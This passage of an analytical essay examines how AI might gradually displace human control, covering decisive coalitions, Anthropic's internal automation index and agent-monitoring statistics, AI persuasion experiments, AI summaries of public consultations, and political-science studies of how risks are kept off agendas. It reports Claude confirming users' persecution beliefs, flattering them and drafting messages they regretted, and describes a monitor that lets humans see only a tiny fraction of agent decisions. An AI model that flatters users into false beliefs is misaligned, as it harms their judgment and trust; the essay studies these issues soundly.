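Arrow's dictator is a minimal coalition of one that is decisive for every choice, so a dictatorship is the smallest possible version of Moon and Boudreaux's end state. Their coalition can also have several members, in which case it corresponds to the oligarchy in a related theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who required consistency only for strict preferences and not for ties. An oligarchy is a single group that wins whenever its members agree, and each member has a veto.

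Both theorems concern which procedures can satisfy which conditions, so neither predicts that a society will drift toward this end state. Many real procedures fail to satisfy Arrow's conditions. RAND's *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* (1999) argues that the untidy bargaining of real politics always breaks at least one of them, which helps make democratic decisions stable without a dictator. Any drift would have to come from the three pathways, and whether they operate widely enough to cause it is an empirical question.

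A single minimal coalition is also not enough to show that people have lost control. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors, and few people would call that a loss of human agency. Conversely, if AI systems took all five seats on the original committee, it would still have ten minimal coalitions under majority rule. The number and size of those coalitions would be far from the end state, even though no people remained on the committee.

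The last coalition could also be a few people. In notes to a podcast episode with Rose Hadshar, Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that a small elite could gain control of political and economic decisions gradually as well as through coups. An observer would therefore need to know which people are in the coalition as well as how many of its members are human.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Coalition counts are directly relevant to the first reason, but they can miss the loss of skills. An office could fire its last competent caseworker without changing who is entitled to decide, and the city would discover that it lacked the skills only when it tried to switch the model off.

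### What Anthropic's index measures

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time. AI companies have started to publish related evidence on how much of their own research AI carries out, but it is thin. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing data comes from tests of what AI can do, which may not reflect how much real work it has taken over.

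The fullest company figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people and software oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. For the first of these it created a prototype that it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The company compiled it from internal work records, including messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

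The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

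These figures describe who does the work, and are much weaker evidence of who can settle a choice. If a supervisor can reject what Claude produces at level 4, a person still belongs to every minimal coalition for that work, just as in February. The index could rise from 26% to 100% without any person losing formal authority. At level 5, where AI would find a problem, choose a solution and deploy it alone, no person would belong to the coalition for that task.

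The rise to 26% may still have moved many smaller decisions to Claude. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still mostly set the goals of today's AI systems, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Claude chooses which logs to read and which explanations to drop, then reports two explanations for the engineer to choose between. This is agenda control on a small scale, and it could happen hundreds of times a day even in a company where every project has a human lead.

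The overall figure of 26% doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks has six categories, which the glossary site Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Claude could lead a great deal of Build and almost none of Decide, or its share could be spread more evenly, and the overall figure could be 26% either way. The more even spread would be a much bigger change in who directs the research. Epoch AI suggests sorting AI usage logs by purpose, with "deciding what experiment to run next" as one of the categories. Such a count would be closer to what Moon and Boudreaux want to measure.

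Anthropic's oversight figures may be more revealing than the index. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analysed that month. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a person.

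For an ordinary action, the working coalition appears to be the agent and the monitor. People keep a good deal of authority over the arrangement because they designed the monitor, assign the tasks and can presumably shut the agents down. But they take part in very few individual decisions. At August's rate, about one case reaches them through this escalation route for every four or five million decisions.

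The index is probably better evidence about implicit influence than about formal authority. A researcher who refuses to work on a project she thinks is dangerous has less leverage if Claude can lead it without her. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says outside reviewers concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, the staff who make those contributions still have considerable leverage, but colleagues in more routine jobs may already have lost some.

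METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind this finding. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, because the company said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Someone trying to map the company's decisive coalitions from outside would face the same obstacle.

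### When the person with the vote does not decide

A coalition count records who is entitled to decide, but that person may approve things she doesn't understand. Suppose each of the six remaining caseworkers gets ninety summaries a day and has to sign every one. The count includes her in every minimal coalition, because no decision is valid without her signature. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has about five minutes for each summary. That might be enough to spot a wrong name, but not to reread a family's file and work out whether the model had ignored something important.

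Human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The delay is mildly reassuring because it suggests that at least some reviewers are really checking the code. Reviewers who approved everything at a glance would not hold up the work. But the delay also gives the company a reason to speed up or replace the reviewers. If it disappeared, an outsider couldn't tell whether the reviewers had better tools or had stopped reading the code.

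Formal authority still matters when things go wrong. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts how the Dutch government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with minimal human intervention, and how these systems helped to produce false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The public could hold ministers accountable for decisions they had not examined one by one, but only after the families had been accused.

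Advice that people always follow is harder to classify. If a caseworker gets a thousand recommendations a month and overrides four, either the model is nearly always right or she has stopped thinking about them. Boudreaux lists the override rate among the signs to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of task an AI handles. He cares most about the trend, which is sensible, but a falling override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because better software and lazier checking would both lower it.

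In some systems, a person could lose control simply by coming to agree with the AI. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) models joint decisions in which who acts depends on how far the person's likely choices differ from the AI's. The difference is measured from 0 to 1, and within a middle range it is also the probability that the person acts. At 0.4, she acts 40% of the time. If a year of reading the AI's suggestions reduces the difference to 0.2, and both values lie within the middle range, she acts half as often, even though nobody has taken any authority away from her.

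Coalition counts also need a way to handle unequal stakes. In one week the housing office might decide 950 routine extensions and 50 evictions. If the model decides the extensions and people decide the evictions, AI makes 95% of the decisions, but people make nearly all the decisions that can leave a family homeless. If the roles are swapped, AI's share falls to 5%, although most residents would be much more worried. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a family in a sublet may disagree with the budget office about them. The people on a committee may also have very different stakes from the people it governs. A committee of three landlords and a committee of three tenants would both count as all-human.

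Even without these complications, coalitions are difficult to observe. Whether a group is decisive depends on what would happen if its members agreed and others objected, and in many organisations this rarely happens. A five-member committee that votes unanimously every month might be controlled by any three of its members, or by a chair whom the other four always follow. An observer couldn't tell which from the written rules or the minutes.

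An observer can sometimes tell who holds a decision by planting errors and seeing whether the person catches them. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and a housing office could slip fifty wrong recommendations into a caseworker's pile. If she catches forty-five, her low override rate probably means the model is good, but if she catches only three, the model is making the decisions and she is just signing them. The test works less well for agenda control, because whoever plants the errors has to know which options are missing from the list.

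## How AI could change what people know and notice

A list with an option missing looks complete to anyone who has never heard of that option. AI could leave people in this position through the epistemic channel, which has four steps:

1. AI selects the information that reaches people.
2. AI drafts what people write and summarises what they read.
3. People practise judgment less.
4. AI output feeds later culture and training data. If the housing office trained its next model on the old model's summaries, whatever they left out about families in sublets would be missing from the new model too.

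The evidence for the first two steps is much stronger than the evidence for the last two. Most of the evidence concerns single conversations or documents, so any conclusion about a whole society requires further assumptions.

### Ideas that no longer need people

The case for worrying about the fourth step comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues. They treat culture, including beliefs, practices, values, art and media, as a population of competing ideas that spread by being copied. Some ideas, such as a good bread recipe, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to remember, repeat and act on them.

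This need limited how harmful an idea could become. A sect that persuaded all its members to stop eating would soon have nobody left to spread its beliefs. A less extreme idea could ruin a community slowly, but that community would tend to lose out to its neighbours, and the idea would fade with it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this limit still allowed great harm, since ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide.

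AI could make culture less dependent on people because it may be able to take over every part they play in it. The printing press copied books, but people still had to write, read and care about them. One AI system can write an article, another can recommend it, and a third can read it and write a reply. Ideas might then spread because they are easy for AI systems to process and reproduce, regardless of their effect on people. In the extreme case, an ideology hostile to people could keep spreading after it had destroyed the communities that believed in it.

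As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm. It is good evidence that AI output can end up in later AI models, but not that an idea can spread without people, since people passed Sydney on when they found it funny or alarming.

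A separate worry is that AI could produce and test new kinds of propaganda or addictive entertainment faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies learn to live with new dangers by developing what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, such as the habit of distrusting emails from strangers who offer money. Companies now usually adjust their models to prevent behaviour like Sydney's, which embarrassed them, but they have less reason to hurry over something users enjoy, such as a chatbot that always takes their side.

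The old limit still applies indirectly for now, because AI runs on electricity and hardware that people supply. An idea that ruined those people would also shut down the machines that spread it. The limit would disappear only if AI could keep the economy running without people, so the extreme case depends on the institutional channel. A milder effect could come much sooner, because one person could use a thousand chatbots to promote an idea that would once have needed a thousand believers to spread it.

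### How AI changes minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

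The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further still. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by just under 7 pence.

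The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across the thirteen groups that the researchers compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. (This describes group averages and doesn't mean that anyone could predict an individual's response so well.)

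Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So whoever sets up the AI has a good deal of power over what people come to believe, because they can choose which claims people hear. However, some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading, and that AI could leave people better informed than the leaflets and speeches it replaces.

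Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

One fourteen-minute conversation with a paid participant therefore has only a small lasting effect, and how such effects would add up across a society is unknown. The views of people who talk to AI every day might shift a little further each time. Or people might hear AI systems argue both sides of every question, in which case opinion would hardly move. Even then, political campaigns would need fewer canvassers, who can refuse to work for a cause they dislike. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that supply the AI could favour one side in political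 contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting research on whether AI persuades people better when it tailors its message to each of them. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains. If the second result holds up, campaigns have less reason to send each person a different private message instead of sending everyone the same one, which opponents can notice and answer much more easily.

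### Handing over judgment

People can hand their judgment to AI even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the study used Claude models to read the conversations and rate their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, to replace the user's moral judgments, and to take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

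About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

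In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, judged their partners, and wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. It distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. Users kept coming back to ask whether they were right.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most of those who adopted a false belief showed no regret, and people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

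Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Cultural antibodies to this sort of problem would be slow to develop, because the people affected like it. Training models directly on such ratings could make the problem worse. When the researchers tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

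The share of conversations that users rated and that had moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or greater willingness to confide in a chatbot, rather than a change in Claude. Claude's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a scale with only four levels. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

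None of this establishes that people's judgment gets worse with disuse, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and couldn't follow anyone over time. They also argue that losing a skill is often harmless, as when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. A lost skill matters if people need it to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. A caseworker's ability to spot an odd refusal is such a skill, because it is one of the few ways the office could find out that its model is wrong. To measure the loss, the office would have to switch the model off for a day each year and compare how well the same caseworkers did from year to year.

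Contact with AI can also build skill. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that could show them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, although their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. But the debaters were studying the AI to beat it, and a caseworker who signs ninety summaries a day doesn't get that kind of practice.

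### When AI writes to the government

*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest but has no time, so she asks an AI to write the comment. If the draft misses what she cares about, she has lost some influence, even though she is capable of writing it well herself.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what such drafts might miss. American federal agencies publish most new regulations in draft and invite comments, and the researchers collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. When an agency added a provision to a rule after the public had commented, it took wording directly from about a quarter of the comments that matched the provision. The researchers then asked five AI models to comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the models' comments with those people had written.

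With a plain request, the models made between 27% and 40% of the claims that people had made. These figures overstate the problem, because the average rulemaking in the test had about 25 human comments from people with very different interests. When the researchers had four of the models write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, the models in most cases produced several times as many claims, and the share rose to between 46% and 60%.

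Differences in the kinds of argument are more revealing because they don't depend on how much each side wrote. The table compares people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model.

| Share of claims that | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |

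The AI comments also opposed a proposal outright in only about 5% of claims, compared with 30% for people. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. Three quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions fairly often, but less than the models did. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model, which sided with unions on 61% of the points where their positions could be compared, and with industry on 68%.

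A model has no experience of its own, and inventing some would be worse. But a tenant who tells a chatbot what happened when her boiler failed may well get a letter that includes those details and is better than one she could have written herself. She could also dictate it in Somali and send it in English, when otherwise she might not have complained at all. The results from Spangher and colleagues bear on what an agency would lose if it asked a model to predict the public's objections instead of consulting the public, or if people let the model choose their arguments. The study didn't test people who work with AI as this tenant does.

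If thousands of people left that choice to the same few models, their comments would probably become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. The study gives a reason to expect this but doesn't measure it. However, the models commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while people commented on 46%, so a model might draw attention to a harmful clause that nobody had read.

### When AI reads what the public wrote

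The second step most directly affects which risks are recognised when officials use AI to summarise what the public has told them. If a summary leaves out a concern, officials may never learn that anyone raised it. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven US federal agencies use AI to help analyse public comments. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses, and several of its departments have tried AI tools on them.

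Few studies have tested whether AI summaries drop minority concerns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does so with opinions that American survey participants wrote for the study. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and had 18 AI models summarise them. They then used a smaller model, which they had trained on human ratings, to score how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

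The researchers identified minority opinions by asking participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans, and by using software to find opinions that were unusual in content. On average, both kinds scored lower than other opinions. The gap reached 0.08 for self-described minorities on the tariff question and averaged 0.03 to 0.04 for the unusual opinions. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

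The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, so it might mark unusual opinions down. The study also compared AI models with one another rather than with human summarisers, who may overlook minorities just as much. An average score also treats all omissions alike. A summary for policymakers could safely leave out one participant's comment that AI helped with brewing kombucha, but not a tenant's report of a gas leak, which might be just as rare.

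The opinions that people felt were in the minority overlapped by less than 10% with those that actually were. People often thought an ordinary view was unusual or didn't realise that they had made an unusual point. An official who asked people whether they felt overlooked would therefore miss many of the concerns that a summary was most likely to drop.

British evaluations of real consultations are more encouraging, though the teams that built the tools carried out the two most detailed ones. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes Consult, a government tool that suggests a list of themes for each question, lets officials edit the list, and then records which themes appear in each response. In a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses. When two reviewers checked the same response, their final labels matched only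 65% of the time.

The evaluation concludes from this that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers started from Consult's labels and corrected them. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft, even if the draft is poor and both are hurrying. Half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less. The reviewers added almost three times as many labels as they removed, so Consult was more likely to miss a point than to add one that wasn't there.

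Consult's accuracy didn't differ between disabled and other respondents, which is important in a consultation on disability benefits. Its ranking of themes also stayed close to the reviewers' ranking, as it did in an earlier Scottish trial described in the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026). But the comparison of rankings in the benefits consultation left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, that would exclude a concern raised by 1,000 people. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a point that wasn't on any list. The evaluation reasonably concludes that no common theme was missing, but a serious, uncommon one could easily be among those 3,200 responses.

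Human analysts also miss rare concerns, and may miss more of them. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department's analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. If one response in a thousand mentions a dangerous junction, an analyst who reads 200 responses has about a four in five chance of never seeing the concern. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, missing it would mean overlooking a hundred people. The department's AI tool reads every response and looks specifically for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights".

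In blind tests, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found. In live use, it found 90% of the themes on the final list, although the reviewers who settled that list had already seen the tool's suggestions. People then check the tool's list against a random sample of responses large enough to give about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing. The check is much less likely to catch a missing theme if that theme is rare.

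Summaries of a smaller consultation are easier to check by hand. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that planners needed more than 60 hours to log and summarise 320 submissions, and that the project team noticed no difference in quality between the planners' summaries and the AI's.

Saving that much time could let governments consult more people and read their responses. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes this case and cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's suggestion that AI could flag contributions that are new or unusually detailed. It also describes Recursive Public, a project that built on a Taiwanese scheme for public input and used AI to group similar arguments and map them. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) suggests that governments could use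 AI to detect new concerns on social media as they arise. Other researchers have trained AI to write statements that people with opposing views can all accept. Such statements could help a divided committee agree, but they would probably leave out a concern that only one side holds.

How Consult and similar tools affect minority concerns will therefore depend a good deal on what officials ask them to look for. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, discussed Consult with 144 members of the public, most were comfortable with it because it handles a small part of the process, people oversee it, and it makes no decisions. But officials will naturally talk about the themes on Consult's dashboard. A concern missing from the dashboard can reach them only if somebody reads an original response that raised it.

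## How exclusion from decisions keeps risks off the agenda

Concerns went missing on their way to officials long before anyone used AI to summarise them. Since the 1960s, some political scientists have argued that the losses follow a pattern, and that a concern is more likely to disappear if the people who hold it have little say. Their work supplies the middle of the argument from exclusion, which runs as follows:

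1. Particular groups notice some risks first.
2. A risk has to pass through several stages before an institution recognises it.
3. When people have no place in decisions, the risks they raise fail at these stages more often.
4. Other people don't raise the same risks for them.
5. So excluding people from decisions shortens the list of risks that institutions recognise.

No single author sets out the argument in this form, so it is a reconstruction. Research on power in towns and villages provides most of the support for the claims about stages and who fails at them. The claims about who notices risks and whether anyone else would raise them belong mostly to social epistemology.

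A longer list is not always a better one. Many alarms are false, and a city that acted on every complaint would never finish investigating. The filter does harm when it throws out sound warnings because of who gave them, and even a small bias can have a large effect if it recurs. Suppose a well-connected resident's warning has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages. It then has a 53% chance of surviving all six. If another resident's chance is 80% at each stage, it is only 26% overall. (This assumes that the stages are independent. If one official's doubts sink a warning at several stages, the sum comes out differently.)

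### The stages of risk recognition

Before an institution recognises a risk, somebody usually has to notice it, name it, report it, convince others it is real, measure it and bring it to decision-makers. In North America, efforts to have industrial pollution recognised as a risk have met obstacles at each of these stages.

People can notice a harm for years without recognising its cause. US Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, emits chemicals including benzene, sulphur dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. Inside Climate News' *In the 'Armpit of the Universe,' a Window Into the Persistent Inequities* describes a resident who began having heart palpitations around the time she moved to the town and had her third child. She attributed them to being an older mother until she learned how air pollution affects the heart. Pollution may not have caused her palpitations, but until she suspected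 it, she had no reason to ask anyone to investigate.

People who report a suspected risk can face retaliation. Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014) summarises research by Shriver, Adams and Messer on how local elites silence people who complain about contamination. When milder methods fail, elites may stigmatise complainants, isolate them, hurt them financially or threaten them. One interviewee recalled a man who would no longer speak to them and who said that raising the issue would harm the town.

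Whether others believe a report of a risk may depend on who assesses it. *The Power of Perception* (Elliott, Cole and colleagues, 1999) describes an assessment of health risks from air in an industrial neighbourhood. Scientific experts did the calculations, with input from a residents' group. The residents did not accept the experts' views and used their own perceptions to their advantage. People outside the process could have disagreed just as strongly, but the experts would have had less reason to address their objections.

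Measurement can also hide a risk that everyone accepts is real. Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, have many sources of pollution close together. According to E&E News' *Biden's other green promise*, regulators typically issue a permit for each plant without counting the combined pollution that residents breathe. Every plant can therefore comply with its permit while the total is dangerous for residents. Inside Climate News' *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* adds that some big polluters could estimate their emissions by methods the government knew were often unreliable.

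A rule may have no effect even after it is adopted. Carl Weigand, who was in charge of air pollution control in the same part of Indiana in 1969, complained that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move its operation. Pollution policies would then go unenforced, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018).

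Risks don't have to go through the stages in this order. A plant in Willowbrook, an affluent suburb of Chicago, was releasing ethylene oxide, a colourless gas that can cause cancer. Type Investigations' *A Tale of Two Toxic Cities* (2019) reports that residents were horrified to learn of their risk, which federal regulators had published in a national assessment. In seven census tracts in and around the suburb, the risk of cancer from air pollution was above 100 per million people, compared with a national average of 32. Regulators assessed the risk before there was any public alarm, so excluding residents from decisions could not have hidden it at first.

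These cases support the claim that recognition has stages and that a risk can be missed at any of them. They are much weaker evidence that risks to excluded people are missed more often. A rich woman with palpitations might also blame her age, and a permit system that ignores accumulated pollution does so wherever plants cluster. A study can support the claim about exclusion only if it compares people who have a say in decisions with people who don't.

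### Decisions that never happen

One way to study power is to count whose proposals succeed. The political scientist Robert Dahl did this for important decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, in a study published in 1961. Different people won on different kinds of issue, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that almost any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it. Like the coalition counts that Moon and Boudreaux propose, this method works only once an issue has come up for decision.

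In *Power*, a book built around a 1974 essay, Lukes (2021) objects that Dahl studied groups that had got into the political system but not those that tried and failed. E. E. Schattschneider had already explained in 1960 why they might fail. He wrote that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". For example, a council that takes objections only from property owners will hear plenty about parking and very little about evictions, even if nobody on the council dislikes tenants.

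Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this kind of filtering "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In a later book, they listed the points at which it can stop a demand for change. People may never voice the demand, or may voice it only in private. It may fail to reach anyone who can act on it. Even if it does, officials may make it ineffective when they carry it out, as in Weigand's complaint about unenforced rules. The six stages of risk recognition add to this list what happens before anyone has a demand to make.

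Their case study was Baltimore. As Lukes summarises it, the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of Black residents by making certain appointments, setting up task forces and supporting some welfare measures. Residents eventually gained access to the city's politics through open struggle, including riots. Counting recognised risks from official documents can therefore mislead, because a city can record a problem, for instance by setting up a task force, to avoid deciding anything about it.

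Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had made the idea too narrow, because power can also prevent grievances from forming. They looked for particular people who had blocked particular grievances, and held that if nobody had a grievance, an observer had to presume that everyone agreed. But people may accept an arrangement because they can't imagine an alternative, think it is natural, or have learned to value it. Lukes calls this power to prevent grievances the third dimension of power, after winning decisions and controlling the agenda. It affects the first two stages of risk recognition, since people fail to notice a harm or don't see it as something that anyone could change.

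Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, applied the three dimensions to Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies owned much of the land. He asked why people living with such glaring inequality protested so little. Gaventa argued that elites first won decisions about resources, then used their position to keep important issues off the agenda, and over time made people feel powerless. A miner whose complaints have all gone nowhere has little reason to file another, and an official who arrives later and sees no new complaints could easily conclude that the miners are content.

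But people may still notice problems that official records leave out. The political scientist James Scott criticised Gaventa for overlooking resistance that people hid from researchers and elites. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls this one of the most useful critiques of his book, and points to grassroots groups in the region that fight destructive mining and unequal taxes. Two of the largest grew out of research by activists who documented who owned the land. These residents had identified and measured the problem themselves. Gaventa asks why so little of their anger reaches national politics. If Scott is right, exclusion does more of its damage at the later stages, and an institution that looks for the residents' knowledge may still find it.

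### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length, is the best-known attempt to explain why an issue stayed off the agenda. It compares Gary and East Chicago, two equally polluted cities with similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

Gary was a one-company town that US Steel had built and made prosperous, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that for a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution because they expected the company to object. When campaigners did raise it, executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing to help or hinder the campaign. One campaigner wished the company had fought them, because then they might have achieved something. The threat of state or federal action eventually helped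 to get the issue onto the agenda, and the company influenced the content of the final ordinance without taking any action.

Under Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition, it is hard to say whether US Steel exercised power here. The definition requires a threat of deprivation that the other side understands, and clear communication of what that side is supposed to do, but US Steel communicated almost nothing. Bachrach and Baratz also discussed a "rule of anticipated reactions", a phrase they took from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. For example, if a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, his perfect record proves very little about his power over Congress. Gary's officials seem to have done something similar by not proposing rules they expected the company to dislike. US Steel had a great deal of implicit influence because the city needed its jobs.

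Crenson then interviewed political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern held more widely. He found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Pollution levels and the social make-up of the population did not fully explain the differences in how cities dealt with pollution. Issues also competed with each other, and people tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern.

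Part of his explanation is economic. Cleaner air helps everyone a little, but the cost falls heavily on a few companies, so they fight harder. That would make many risks harder to get onto the agenda even in a city where everybody had an equal say.

The comparison of the two cities can't separate all the possible causes. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance, and Crenson thought that party machines had little interest in an issue that gave them no specific favours to hand out. The data from 51 cities help with this, but the interviews are hard to interpret because a leader who has watched pollution rules stall might conclude that industry must be powerful. Industry's reputation for power could then be partly a result of inaction rather than its cause.

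Institutions left over from earlier periods may also matter. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of control after the Second World War while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind, even though both states were heavily industrialised and worried about staying competitive. Szymanski explores how inherited institutions shaped what officials in each state could do. If these institutions also vary between cities, they could account for some of the delay that Crenson attributed to industry.

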